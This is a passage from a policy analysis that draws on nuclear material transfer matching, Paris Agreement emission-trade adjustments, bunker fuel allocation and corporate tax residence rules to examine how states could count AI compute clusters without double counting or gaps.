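
| Year of shipment | Records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Unmatched |
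|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 (1.5%) |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 (0.9%) |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 (1.2%) |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 (9.0%) |

The jump in 1985 is mostly due to delays. Many receivers had not yet reported shipments from the end of the year, because transport takes time and receivers then have up to two months to report. Nardi adds that the older unmatched records involved far less material than a nuclear explosive would need.

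By 2016, the Agency was receiving reports of about 500,000 transfers a year, presumably most of them within countries. Gilligan and colleagues found that the Agency's software matched about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones, a slightly lower share than in 1985. They do not say how many transfers remained unmatched after staff checked the rest by hand. They suggested publishing such figures by country to embarrass the slower states into resolving their cases.

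The software fails mainly because the two reports describe the same material differently. Nardi found that receivers often did not know the name the sender had given a batch, or replaced it with their own. If the sender also typed the wrong country code, even a person might not find the match. A receiver can also split one batch into several or merge several into one. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues had to allow for both when they built a shared ledger to test faster matching (*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, 2019).

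Some reporting gaps have a legal cause. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to sign agreements like INFCIRC/153, and they report exports and imports voluntarily. Gilligan and colleagues note that a sender may choose to report a transfer that the receiver does not report.

### A Russian-owned plant on Türkiye's account

The closest nuclear parallel to an enclave cluster is Akkuyu, a power plant with four Russian-designed reactors under construction on Türkiye's southern coast. It is the first plant abroad that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is building to own and operate itself, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Türkiye Builds Nuclear Plant With Russia to Boost Energy Security*. Territorial attribution would assign the plant to Türkiye, and operator attribution to Russia.

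Türkiye is the state that has to declare the plant's nuclear material. This follows from its agreement with the Agency, which is based on INFCIRC/153, together with two Turkish legal texts from 2022.

Türkiye's *Nuclear Regulation Law* (2022) allows only Turkish citizens and companies founded under Turkish law to hold an operating licence. Rosatom therefore needs a Turkish company to run the plant, whoever owns that company's shares. The law requires anyone who carries out nuclear activities to comply with Türkiye's safeguards treaties, and licensed companies must keep records and send the regulator any information it demands. Under the *Presidential Decree on Organisation and Duties of the Nuclear Regulatory Authority* (2022), the regulator runs the national accounting system for nuclear material and accompanies the Agency's inspectors.

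The information goes from the Russian-owned operator to the Turkish regulator and then to the Agency. This division of work would suit enclave clusters too, because the operator has the records while the host has the legal duty to report and the power to enforce it.

Nuclear material counts under safeguards even while the reactor is idle. Daily Sabah reported that the first fuel arrived on 27 April 2023, giving Akkuyu the status of a nuclear facility. In June 2026 the operator was still rehearsing with 163 dummy fuel assemblies, which contained no nuclear material (World Nuclear News, *Dummy fuel successfully loaded in Akkuyu 1*, 2026). In November, Rosatom hoped to start loading real fuel in December (World Nuclear News, *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'*, 2026). Under paragraph 91, the fuel became Türkiye's responsibility on arrival at the latest, more than three years before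 anyone could use it. A similar rule for chips would settle whether to count them on delivery or on installation.

Used fuel also stays on the account. Turkish law requires the plant to store it on site for as long as the plant operates, and a change of owner would not move the fuel to another state's account. Under the US diffusion rule, by contrast, the sale of a cluster could move it from a company's limit to a country's, even with no physical change to the chips.

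Akkuyu is an easier case than it looks because Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no duty to declare all its civilian material and has no complete national account in which Akkuyu's fuel could appear a second time. A Japanese-owned plant in Türkiye would be a harder case, although paragraphs 41 and 91 would probably still place its fuel on Türkiye's account alone.

The other reason is that Türkiye has kept authority over the site. Its regulator may inspect at any hour, with or without warning. A Saudi Private Hub would also have a foreign operator, but it would be governed by foreign law and closed to Saudi inspectors.

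### Labels for the suppliers' conditions

Türkiye's account does not record every state with an interest in the material. Countries that sell uranium often attach conditions, such as that it be used only for peaceful purposes or that they approve any resale to a third country. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries on terms that rule out military use, according to *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018). These terms still apply after the material enters another state's inventory.

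States track these conditions through obligation accounting. Each batch stays in the inventory of the state where it is located and carries a label for every supplier whose conditions apply. Australia and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, keep such records. Euratom's guidance, which Lexaris reproduces, covers "particular safeguard obligations" under accountancy and transfers between states in a separate chapter.

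One batch can carry two labels. If an American plant enriches Australian uranium, the product will normally be subject to both countries' conditions. Suppose state B then holds three batches:

| Batch | In B's inventory (kg) | Australian label (kg) | US label (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian uranium, enriched in the US | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| US uranium | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| B's own uranium | 100 | 0 | 0 |
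| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 900 |

The two label columns add up to 1,500 kg, although B has only 1,000 kg. This is harmless as long as nobody adds the labels to find out how much uranium exists. Australia can see how much material its conditions cover, and the world total uses only the inventory column.

Labels have to carry over when material is mixed, because nobody can sort the atoms afterwards. If a plant blends 600 kg of labelled uranium with 400 kg of unlabelled uranium of the same quality, 60% of the output is usually labelled. The conditions can also extend to new material. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained in 1994 that supplier approval in the American system covers material a foreign country produces using US exports, such as plutonium from a reactor that burns American fuel.

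States can also exchange labels without moving any uranium. Suppose a power company in state C has bought 100 kg of Australian-labelled uranium held in state B, and C already has 100 kg of the same enrichment without that label. B removes the label from 100 kg of its stock, and C adds it to 100 kg of its own.

| | B's inventory | B's Australian label | C's inventory | C's Australian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
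| Before | 1,000 kg | 600 kg | 400 kg | 0 kg |
| After | 1,000 kg | 500 kg | 400 kg | 100 kg |

Neither inventory changes, and Australia's conditions still cover 600 kg. The company avoids the cost and risk of a shipment. Australia accepts the exchange only if the two lots are equivalent and C has agreed to Australia's conditions.

The supplier depends on the holders' records for all of this. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found in 1994 that the main American tracking system could not follow all the material the United States had supplied. The system lacked data that other countries were not required to report under the supply agreements, and its other data were only as good as those countries' reports. The Agency's inventory would not have filled the gap, since it covers material regardless of origin.

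### How far the comparison with chips holds

Chips should be easier to match than uranium. A chip with a serial number keeps that number when it changes owners or countries, so a sender's list of 5,000 numbers should be identical to the receiver's. Nobody has to weigh the chips, and they keep their numbers when two deliveries are merged. For nuclear material, Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) proposed something similar in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names*, which was to link batch names to the numbers on their containers so that matching would be faster. Matching chips could still fail if sellers forged or removed the serial numbers, and inspectors would have to open servers to read some of them.

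The transfer rule would also work for chips. A shipment from Taiwan to Norway by way of Singapore would move from Taiwan's account to Norway's at an agreed point, and Singapore would not have to count it. If the chips disappeared in Singapore, Taiwan and Norway would know which of them had to explain the loss.

The comparison is weaker once the chips are running. Somebody would have to remove Akkuyu's fuel from the plant to make a weapon from it, so inspectors can learn most of what they need from knowing where the fuel is. But a customer in another country can train a model on a cluster in Norway and download the result without moving a chip. Norway's account would still be correct, but it would not record that use. A compute register could add labels for the operator and the customer, but states could not exchange these as they exchange labels on uranium, because each would describe who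 runs or uses particular machines.

Immunity is a further obstacle. The model agreement obliges each state to ensure that inspectors can do their work, and a host might be unable to do this if it had promised not to enter a foreign-run cluster. The nearest nuclear equivalent is paragraph 14, which lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel. Inspectors lose access for as long as that use lasts, but the state must still keep the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material.

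## Emissions under the Paris Agreement and fuel for international transport

Unlike nuclear accounts, which track a material that inspectors can weigh, climate accounts also have to cover emissions that were avoided. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets one state pay for a cut in another and count it toward its own target, so the two states could both claim the same cut. The opposite problem also occurs, since no state's total includes emissions from the fuel that ships and aircraft burn on international trips.

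### How one cut can count for two states

Each party to the Paris Agreement sets its own climate target and reports the emissions from its territory. Article 6.2 lets states trade emission reductions. *Switzerland thought it was reducing emissions. Analysts raised doubts* (Mulkern, 2025) describes one such deal. Switzerland funds farmers in Ghana who grow rice in a way that should release less methane, and it can receive credit for the reduction.

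Any real reduction in emissions lowers Ghana's own total, because the fields are in Ghana. If Switzerland also subtracts the same tonnes from its total, they are counted twice. To prevent this, the selling country adds the tonnes back to its balance and the buying country subtracts them from its own. This pair of entries is called a corresponding adjustment.

Suppose a seller would have emitted 52 million tonnes, but a project the buyer pays for cuts this to 50 million. The buyer emits 40 million.

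| Million tonnes | Actual emissions | Balance if both claim the cut | Balance after the adjustment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 50 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Buyer | 40 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Sum | 90 | 88 | 90 | 89 |

If the buyer and seller both claim the cut, both meet their targets and the sum omits 2 million tonnes of real emissions. The world total is then too low, whereas counting a cluster twice makes it too high. The adjustment corrects the sum, but the seller then misses its target by 1 million tonnes. A seller close to its target therefore has a reason to avoid the adjustment or the sale. Kenya refused to authorise some credits because of the effect on its own climate goals, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Bonn chance* (2026).

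The adjustment keeps the total correct even if the project achieves nothing. The seller would then emit 52 million tonnes and add 2 million, for a balance of 54 million. With the buyer's 38 million, the balances would sum to 92 million, which is what the two countries emitted. The failure would leave the seller further from its target, although this would matter little if the target were very loose.

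The seller's and buyer's adjustments may not match when a target covers a single year. If a seller's target covered only 2030 and it sold 10 million tonnes between 2021 and 2029, it would have no sales to add back in 2030. The guidance that governments adopted in Glasgow under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2021) lets such a state average its sales over the decade, so it would add 1 million tonnes in 2030. But a buyer with a budget for the whole decade could subtract all 10 million, and both states would have followed the rules.

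### Reports, checks and mismatches

Governments settled most of the checking procedure in Baku in November 2024, in a decision published as UNFCCC (2024). Each state in a deal files three kinds of report:

- An initial report describes the deal, including how the state will authorise trades, track them and apply adjustments.
- An annual table lists the quantities that the state has authorised, transferred, acquired or used.
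- A regular report, due every two years, includes summary tables that the UN's reporting platform fills in from the annual data.

Software then compares the annual tables within each state's submission and between partners. If the seller records a transfer of 2 million tonnes and the buyer records an acquisition of 2.1 million, the platform publishes the label "Checked, inconsistencies identified". The comparison resembles the matching of nuclear exports and imports, except that the result is public.

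A mismatch sets off the following steps:

1. Both states make "reasonable efforts" to resolve it and file revised tables until the software finds no difference.
2. In the meantime, the decision asks them not to count the affected reductions toward their targets if the mismatch would change their balances.
3. A team of experts reviews the reports and decides whether the mismatch is significant or persistent.
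4. If it is, the platform shows how long it has lasted and whether the state has failed to respond.
5. If it also affects a state's balance, the secretariat notifies the annual conference of the parties.

None of these steps determines whether 2 million or 2.1 million is correct. The Baku decision encourages the lead reviewers to contact the Paris Agreement's compliance committee about significant and persistent mismatches, but the committee has no power to punish. The review teams only recommend changes, as UNFCCC's review of Ghana's report shows. A state may wait until its next scheduled report to make them. If a government ignored every recommendation, it would be publicly embarrassed, but its figures would remain in place.

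### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 found

The first review teams met in Bonn in October 2024. UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) summarises the results for the five countries whose reviews were complete a year later: Ghana, Guyana, Switzerland, Thailand and Vanuatu. The countries had written something on every required point, but the reviewers found inconsistencies in their accounts of authorising trades, tracking them and applying corresponding adjustments, among other subjects. The reviewers thought three of the countries needed help reducing the risk that partners in the same deal would report differently.

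The second round took place in December 2025. By June 2026 the secretariat had released reviews of eight more countries, including Rwanda, Cambodia and the Maldives. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns for stricter carbon markets, found that the reviewers had raised problems with environmental integrity in every one. Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) reported that UN teams had declared inconsistencies in every review to date.

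This record sounds worse than it is, because an "inconsistency" in these reviews means that a report falls short of the guidance, for example by not properly explaining how a baseline was chosen. It does not mean that two states claimed the same tonne. Initial reports describe how a state intends to do its accounting, so reviewing them gives little evidence about whether the adjustments will match.

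Carbon Market Watch also complain that none of the eight countries provided the supplementary information agreed in Baku, such as how the public can scrutinise a deal. But this information seems to have been optional, since the conference presidency's draft, UNFCCC's *Matters relating to cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2024), asked states only to "consider" including it.

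### How an adjustment can fail

A seller might revoke its authorisation after the buyer has paid. The seller's authorisation triggers the adjustment, as OECD's *The birth of an ITMO* (2022) explains. (An ITMO, or internationally transferred mitigation outcome, is the reduction that the states trade.) Before the Baku conference, states could change or revoke authorisations at any time, according to IETA's *Article 6 Position Briefs ahead of COP29* (2024), a paper from an emissions-trading industry group. If the seller in the example revoked its authorisation after the buyer had used the 2 million tonnes, and made no adjustment, the balances would go back to 50 and 38.

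The Baku draft would prevent most of this. A change to the authorisation could not affect reductions after their "first transfer", the event that commits the seller to an adjustment, unless the terms of the authorisation allowed it. For a sale to another state, the first transfer is normally when the reduction first moves between the two states. For other uses, such as a sale to an airline, the seller may choose the authorisation, the issuance of the credit, or its use as the first transfer. Choosing use gives the seller more time to change the authorisation.

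Late reports are a more ordinary weakness. If the software lacks the information it needs for a comparison, it shows "Null, information for check not available". The request not to use disputed reductions covers only those the check has found inconsistent, so on its wording a buyer could use reductions whose seller had not yet filed anything. The first two-yearly reports were due at the end of 2024, but in November 2026 a draft conference text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), was still encouraging some states to submit theirs. The poorest countries and small island states, which include several sellers such as Malawi and the Maldives, may file these reports at their own discretion.

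The system is also short of money. At the end of October 2025, the secretariat could not afford to start buying the permanent platform. Its interim platform listed 39 deals but only 17 initial reports. The secretariat had only just begun to build checks for inconsistencies between entries. Until then, its software tested whether a table had the right structure and content to go into the database, which UNFCCC's annual report describes as the first of two phases.

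### Why an enclave cluster may have nothing to adjust

An AI agreement could use the same arithmetic. In the first section's example, state H counted a foreign-run cluster by territory and state O counted it by operator, so their combined total was 100,000 H100-equivalents too high. If H subtracted 100,000 and O kept its entry, the total would be correct. The lesson from Article 6 is that both states should record the same item under a shared identifier, so that a missing or unequal entry shows up as a mismatch.

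But a corresponding adjustment needs a transaction that both sides acknowledge. Ghana and Switzerland have to agree on a deal before either can report a transfer, and Ghana knows it is giving up a claim. When a company from O rents a building in H and fills it with chips, neither government has sold anything to the other. H may see no reason to subtract a cluster in its territory from its total, and O may not know that H has counted it. Without an authorisation, the software would have no pair of entries to look for.

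Some enclave clusters, such as a Saudi Private Hub, require a bilateral agreement, which could specify which state counts the chips and which one subtracts them. A Virtual Hub or an ordinary American data centre in Norway requires no such agreement.

### Fuel outside every national total

Under the climate regime, states report the fuel sold on their territory to ships and aircraft on international trips, known as bunker fuel, on a separate line and exclude it from their national totals. Shipping alone produces around 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

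This differs from an undeclared cluster because the missing amount is reported on separate lines, which anyone can add to the national totals to get a world total. But for years those lines were incomplete because only the richer countries with targets reported them. About a third of the carbon dioxide from international aviation fuel in 1999 came from fuel sold in other countries, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*. Airlines from the richer countries may have burned much of that fuel.

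Negotiators tried to assign the fuel to states. UNFCCC (1996) set out eight options, and the Dutch consultancy CE Delft (2000) later calculated what they would mean for individual countries. To see how the options differ, suppose a ship registered in Panama and run by a Danish company buys 2,000 tonnes of fuel in Singapore. It carries a Swiss trader's goods from China to the Netherlands, and the goods continue to Germany by train. Burning the fuel produces about 6,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

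| Option | Basis | State that would count the emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No allocation | None |
| 2 | Each state's share of national emissions | All of them, in proportion |
| 3 | Place of fuel sale | Singapore |
| 4 | Nationality of the carrier, or country of registration | Denmark or Panama |
| 5 | Route of the ship or aircraft | China, the Netherlands or both |
| 6 | Route of the passengers or cargo | China, Germany or both |
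| 7 | Origin of the passengers, or owner of the cargo | Switzerland |
| 8 | National space where the emissions occur | Coastal states along the route, and none for the high seas |

Options 3 and 4 correspond roughly to attributing compute by territory and by operator, and option 7 is close to attributing it by customer. A cluster's chips at least stay in one place, whereas a single voyage can connect a ship to seven states.

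### Why the allocation talks failed

In 1996 the convention's technical body kept options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for further work. The others had obvious defects. Option 8 would have left out fuel burned on the high seas, and option 2 would have assigned a landlocked country emissions from ships that never served it.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency lists questions that negotiators could ask of each remaining option, such as whether a state could control the emissions assigned to it, whether the data would be precise enough, and whether the polluter would pay. No option did well on all of them. Option 3 had the best data because fuel sellers keep good records, but it would have assigned Singapore the emissions of ships that merely stopped there to refuel. Ships could also avoid a strict country by refuelling elsewhere. Under option 4, a shipowner could re-register a ship in another country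 with some paperwork. Options 5 and 6 follow the traffic more closely, but they need records of every voyage or every container, and an extra stop could change which country is assigned the emissions.

Countries also disagreed about fairness, which better data could not have settled. A later CE Delft paper attributes the deadlock mainly to a conflict between two sets of principles. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, applies the same rules to all ships regardless of nationality, while the climate convention expected richer countries to act first. If only the richer countries had to limit the fuel assigned to them, two identical ships on the same route could face different rules because of their flags or the ports where they refuelled.

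Article 2.2 of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol required the richer countries to limit these emissions by working through the IMO and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). More than a decade later, in 2010 and 2011, climate negotiators were mostly taking note of the two agencies' reports and inviting more, according to UNFCCC's chronology.

### Rules for a whole industry

ICAO and the IMO regulate the industry directly, which avoids adding the fuel to any state's total. In 2016 ICAO adopted CORSIA, an offsetting scheme under which airlines buy credits to compensate for growth in the sector's emissions above a baseline. Each airline reports to one state, normally the one that registered its flight code with ICAO. If the airline has no code, it reports to the state that issued its operating certificate or, failing that, the state where the company is legally registered. CORSIA therefore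 uses a form of operator attribution, but only to decide which state supervises each airline.

The credits still need a corresponding adjustment because they come from projects in states with their own targets. If the seller in the earlier example sold its 2 million tonnes to airlines, it would add them back as before, but no buying state would subtract them. A missing adjustment would be harder to notice because no second government would file a matching entry. This is presumably why the Baku draft told sellers to have "robust arrangements" for learning when someone uses such a credit.

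Shipping has taken longer. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that would have set two tiers of limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel from 2028. Ships that missed the limits would have had to buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on the tier. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Because the obligation falls on the ship, the framework does not need to assign the emissions to a country.

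The IMO has not adopted the framework. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it in October 2025. At a further session that ended on 4 December 2026, members put off the decision again and agreed instead on an outline for a new package. The package would start with one set of limits and split them into two at an unspecified later date, and it might let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao). The IMO's secretary-general stressed that the outline "is not agreed text", according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. The next session is on 8 April 2027.

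While the IMO negotiates, regional rules apply, and they can bring back double counting. The European Union charges ships for half the emissions of a voyage between an EU port and a non-EU port, which is a version of option 5. If the state at the other end charged for the whole voyage, the ship would pay for 150% of its emissions. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that this is why shipowners want an IMO measure to replace regional charges.

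Bunker fuel shows that listing an unassigned item separately keeps it visible but gives nobody a duty to limit it. If negotiators of an AI agreement created an international account for unassigned clusters, they would need to agree at the same time on limits and a supervisor. Climate negotiators postponed those decisions in the 1990s, and there is still no global price on ships' emissions.

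## Companies resident in two countries or none under tax treaties

Fuel for international shipping stays outside every national total because governments could not agree on a rule for it. Company profits can go untaxed in every country even when each government has a clear rule, and a company can arrange its affairs to make this happen.

A state normally taxes its resident companies on their worldwide profits and other companies only on profits that arise on its territory. Some states treat a company as resident if it is registered there, and others if its directors manage it there. A company can fail both tests if it is registered in a state that looks at management and managed in a state that looks at registration.

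### Three Apple subsidiaries without a country

In May 2013 the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Apple had three foreign subsidiaries that, according to the company, were not tax resident anywhere. Its *Subcommittee to Examine Offshore Profit Shifting and Tax Avoidance by Apple Inc* describes them as part of a network that saved Apple billions of dollars in US income tax.

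Apple had registered the three companies in Ireland and managed them from the United States. US law treated a company as American only if its founders had registered it in the United States, so these were Irish. Ireland treated them as resident only if their directors managed them from Ireland, so they were not Irish either. (Since 1999 Ireland had counted most companies registered there as resident, but an exemption for groups with a trading business in the country covered Apple's.)

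The subcommittee gave figures for two of the companies. Apple Operations International, a holding company with no employees, had income of about $30 billion from 2009 to 2012 and paid no corporate income tax to any national government for five years. Apple Sales International had income of $74 billion over the same four years. In 2011 it earned $22 billion before tax and paid about $10 million in tax, a rate of 0.05%. The two totals overlap because the holding company's income was mostly dividends from companies below it, including Apple Sales International.

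The subcommittee did not accuse Apple of breaking the law, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, testified that the company paid all the tax it owed. As a backstop, the United States taxed some income of American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but exceptions to those rules let Apple postpone US tax on $44 billion over the four years. Some of this tax was only delayed. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-off tax on accumulated foreign profits, under which Apple expected to pay about $38 billion.

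Ireland closed the gap in two steps. A 2013 law stopped companies registered in Ireland from being resident nowhere because of a mismatch with another country's residence test, and applied to existing companies from January 2015. A 2014 law made companies registered from 2015 onward resident in Ireland unless a tax treaty assigned them to another country. Older companies had until the end of 2020 to adjust. The first law still allowed Apple to make its Irish-registered companies tax resident elsewhere, and leaked documents published in 2017 showed that Apple Operations International had moved its tax residence to Jersey, where most companies pay no tax on their profits.

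In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, plus interest, because Ireland had let two Apple subsidiaries assign most of their profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises. Ireland fought the order, partly to protect its reputation with foreign investors, until the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2024. A government may therefore disclaim something this valuable if claiming it would drive away business.

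### The same two laws in reverse

The US and Irish tests that left Apple's subsidiaries without a tax residence could also make a company resident in both countries if it was incorporated in the United States and managed from Ireland.

| Registered in | Managed from | Resident in the US | Resident in Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | yes | no |
| Ireland | Ireland | no | yes |
| US | Ireland | yes | yes |
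| Ireland | US | no | no |

Both governments' laws are the same in every row, so whether two states tax the company or none does depends on the company's structure. Similarly, in the first section's example, two states both counted one foreign-run AI cluster and neither counted the other. Chip export law avoids such conflicts between national headquarters tests only because one US agency applies all the tests.

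### Choosing one of two residences

Many tax treaties include a tie-breaker for companies that both states treat as resident. Most follow the model treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which mainly represents richer countries. For decades the model assigned such a company to the state of its "place of effective management", roughly where people made its most important decisions.

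Each tax authority could apply this test without asking the other, but companies could influence the result by moving board meetings. In 2017 the OECD replaced it with case-by-case agreement, in which the two authorities try to choose one state after considering where managers run the company, where it was registered and any other relevant factors. Many governments kept the older test when they had the chance to update their treaties, so both approaches remain in use.

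The new clause does not require the authorities to agree. If they do not, the company remains resident in both states under their national laws and loses the treaty's reliefs, except any the authorities agree to grant. These reliefs include lower taxes on dividends, interest and royalties from the other state, and credits or exemptions that prevent double taxation.

Suppose a company resident in states A and B earns $100 million in a third country that does not tax it. A's tax rate is 25% and B's is 20%. If the two tax authorities agree to treat the company as resident only in A, it pays $25 million. If they cannot agree, and neither state's own law gives a credit for the other's tax, it pays $45 million. This puts pressure on companies to avoid structures that leave their residence unclear, but the authorities are under little pressure to agree because both can collect tax until they do.

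A tie-breaker applies only when both states claim a company as resident, so it would not have helped with Apple's subsidiaries until Ireland had claimed them. Ireland's 2014 law sensibly made sure first that at least one state claims each company, then left treaties to remove the duplicates.

### Negotiation and arbitration

Governments also negotiate over individual tax disputes through the mutual agreement procedure in their treaties. Under the OECD model, a typical case goes as follows:

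1. A company that believes it faces tax contrary to the treaty complains to either state's tax authority, within three years of first learning of the tax.
2. If the complaint seems justified, that authority tries to solve the problem alone.
3. If it cannot, it negotiates with the other state's authority. They must try to agree but need not succeed.
4. In treaties with an arbitration clause, the company can send any unresolved issues to arbitrators after two years, unless a court in either state has already decided them.

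The arbitrators' decision binds both states unless the company rejects the settlement based on it. In one common format, each authority submits a proposed answer and the arbitrators choose one of the two without giving reasons. The EU also has a directive on settling tax disputes. The European Commission proposed to amend it in June 2026, according to KPMG Meijburg & Co's *Insights from the Dutch MAP Annual Report 2025*.

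Ordinary arbitration clauses probably do not cover the choice of a company's residence. They deal with taxation that breaches the treaty, but under the 2017 text the treaty itself withholds a company's reliefs when the authorities fail to agree on its residence. Negotiators who wanted arbitration on such questions would need to provide for it explicitly.

The procedure usually works, but slowly. Cases closed in 2024 had taken 27.4 months on average, according to the OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025). Of these, 76% were fully resolved and 4% ended without agreement. The 4% looks better than it should because it excludes disputes that are still open, nearly a fifth of which were more than four years old.

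Transfer pricing cases took an average of 30.9 months. They concern the prices that parts of a company charge each other, which affect how much profit each country may tax. American cases of this kind took 39.6 months, up from 28.5 the year before, according to EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025). All other disputes, including those over residence, averaged 24.5 months. The OECD has since published figures for 2025 that show faster resolution and a record number of closed cases, according to headlines in Orbitax's *OECD Tax News*.

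Even the number of disputes is uncertain. BDO's *OECD* gives 1,265 transfer pricing cases started in 2024, while Pinner's *OECD Reports Sharp Uptick In Transfer Pricing Dispute Cases* (2025) gives more than 2,500. The second figure is about twice the first, as one would expect if each case had been counted once for each state. Neither source confirms this, but the OECD acknowledges in its *MAP Statistics FAQs* that its totals for older cases contain this kind of double counting. Newer cases follow common reporting rules.

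Companies can also ask two governments to agree on transfer prices in advance. The process took even longer in 2024, at 39.6 months on average, and the share of requests that governments rejected or closed without agreement rose from 12% to over 19%. The OECD (2026) has tried to improve dispute handling with a new manual of 59 best practices, which it calls aspirational.

Governments could not wait this long to count an AI cluster. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the computing power sold each quarter would rise about eightfold during a dispute of 27.4 months. By the time two governments agreed on a cluster, it might be too outdated to matter, so one of them would have to count it in the meantime.

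### A queue of claims under the global minimum tax

The global minimum tax avoids much of this negotiation by ranking the states' claims. It aims to make multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a group pays less in one country, other governments can collect the difference as a top-up tax.

The state where the profit arises can collect the tax first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the state of the group's ultimate parent company can collect it, or failing that, the state of a parent company lower in the group. If no parent's state collects it, other states where the group operates share it. Each state's share is based half on the number of employees the group has there and half on the value of its physical assets there.

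Suppose a group with its parent in state P earns $100 million in state S and pays 5% tax there. If we ignore an allowance for payroll and physical assets, the top-up is 10% of the profit, or $10 million. The group also operates in states T and U. T has 70% of the employees and half of the physical assets that the group has in those two states.

| States with the relevant top-up rule | S collects | P collects | T collects | U collects |
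|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, P, T and U | $10m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, T and U | 0 | $10m | 0 | 0 |
| T and U only | 0 | 0 | $6m | $4m |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group pays the same $10 million in each of the first three rows, so if S leaves the profit untaxed, S gives up revenue without saving the group any tax. S therefore has a good reason to tax the profit. The bottom row shows that the queue works only if at least one state in it has adopted the rules.

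The OECD's model rules also assign each company to a state. A company that is resident nowhere is assigned to the state where it was registered, which would have placed all three Apple subsidiaries in Ireland. If two states treat a company as resident, the treaty between them determines its location. If they have no treaty, or cannot agree under it, the company is assigned to the state where it paid more tax that year. If those amounts are equal, it is assigned to the state where its payroll and physical assets qualify it for the larger allowance. In the rare case that the allowances are also equal, the rules normally treat the company as stateless and calculate its top-up tax separately, so its profits are still counted.

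### The 2026 exception for American groups

The United States has not adopted these rules, but its companies have subsidiaries in many countries that have. The US government objected to other states collecting top-up tax from American groups. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* links the talks to disputes over tariffs and digital services taxes, and reports that some EU members were still objecting in December 2025. On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations announced a compromise.

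From 2026, a group whose ultimate parent is American can opt out of the second and third stages of the queue. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains the rationale that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. American groups must still pay any first-stage top-up tax in the country where the profit arises, according to Grant Thornton's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* calls these domestic taxes a "primary mechanism" for protecting local tax revenue.

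The source state now has the first right to tax an American group's profits there, followed by the United States under its own rules. Those rules are looser in one respect, because they combine a company's foreign profits instead of checking each country separately. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in source state S, taxed at 5%, and $100 million in another country, taxed at 25%, so it pays $30 million abroad. Under the US law in force since the start of 2026, the tax on its $200 million of foreign profits would be about 12.6%, or $25.2 million, before credits. Credits for 90% of the foreign tax come to $27 million, so the group owes the United States nothing more. If S has no top-up tax, nobody collects the $10 million that a non-American group would have to pay on the same profits in S.

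The exception is also formally open to other countries. Grant Thornton lists conditions that include a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15% and a system for taxing foreign profits. Only the United States had qualified when Grant Thornton wrote. The relief also depends on other governments writing it into their own law, so EY (2026) advised American companies to watch what each government does. The OECD will review the arrangement by 2029 and may change it, according to Skadden's *OECD Publishes Pillar Two* (2026).

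### What needs a common authority or reciprocity

Two governments can apply a fixed tie-breaker, such as the place of registration, without any institution above them. The other remedies require more.

Case-by-case agreement depends on reciprocity. Tax authorities deal with the same counterparts repeatedly, and each wants relief for its own companies, so an authority that concedes a case today may receive a concession next year. Two states that share only one large cluster would have far fewer concessions to exchange.

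When states tax in a set order, they need shared information and some central decisions, because the second state has to know whether the first has already collected. Multinational groups therefore file a standard return that governments can exchange. According to Orbitax's headlines, France and Germany have ratified the agreement for these exchanges, and Indonesia and Malaysia have signed it. The participating countries also judge together whether a national tax meets the common standard, and the OECD records the result centrally. Otherwise, each state could decide for itself that the tax of the state ahead of it didn't meet the standard.

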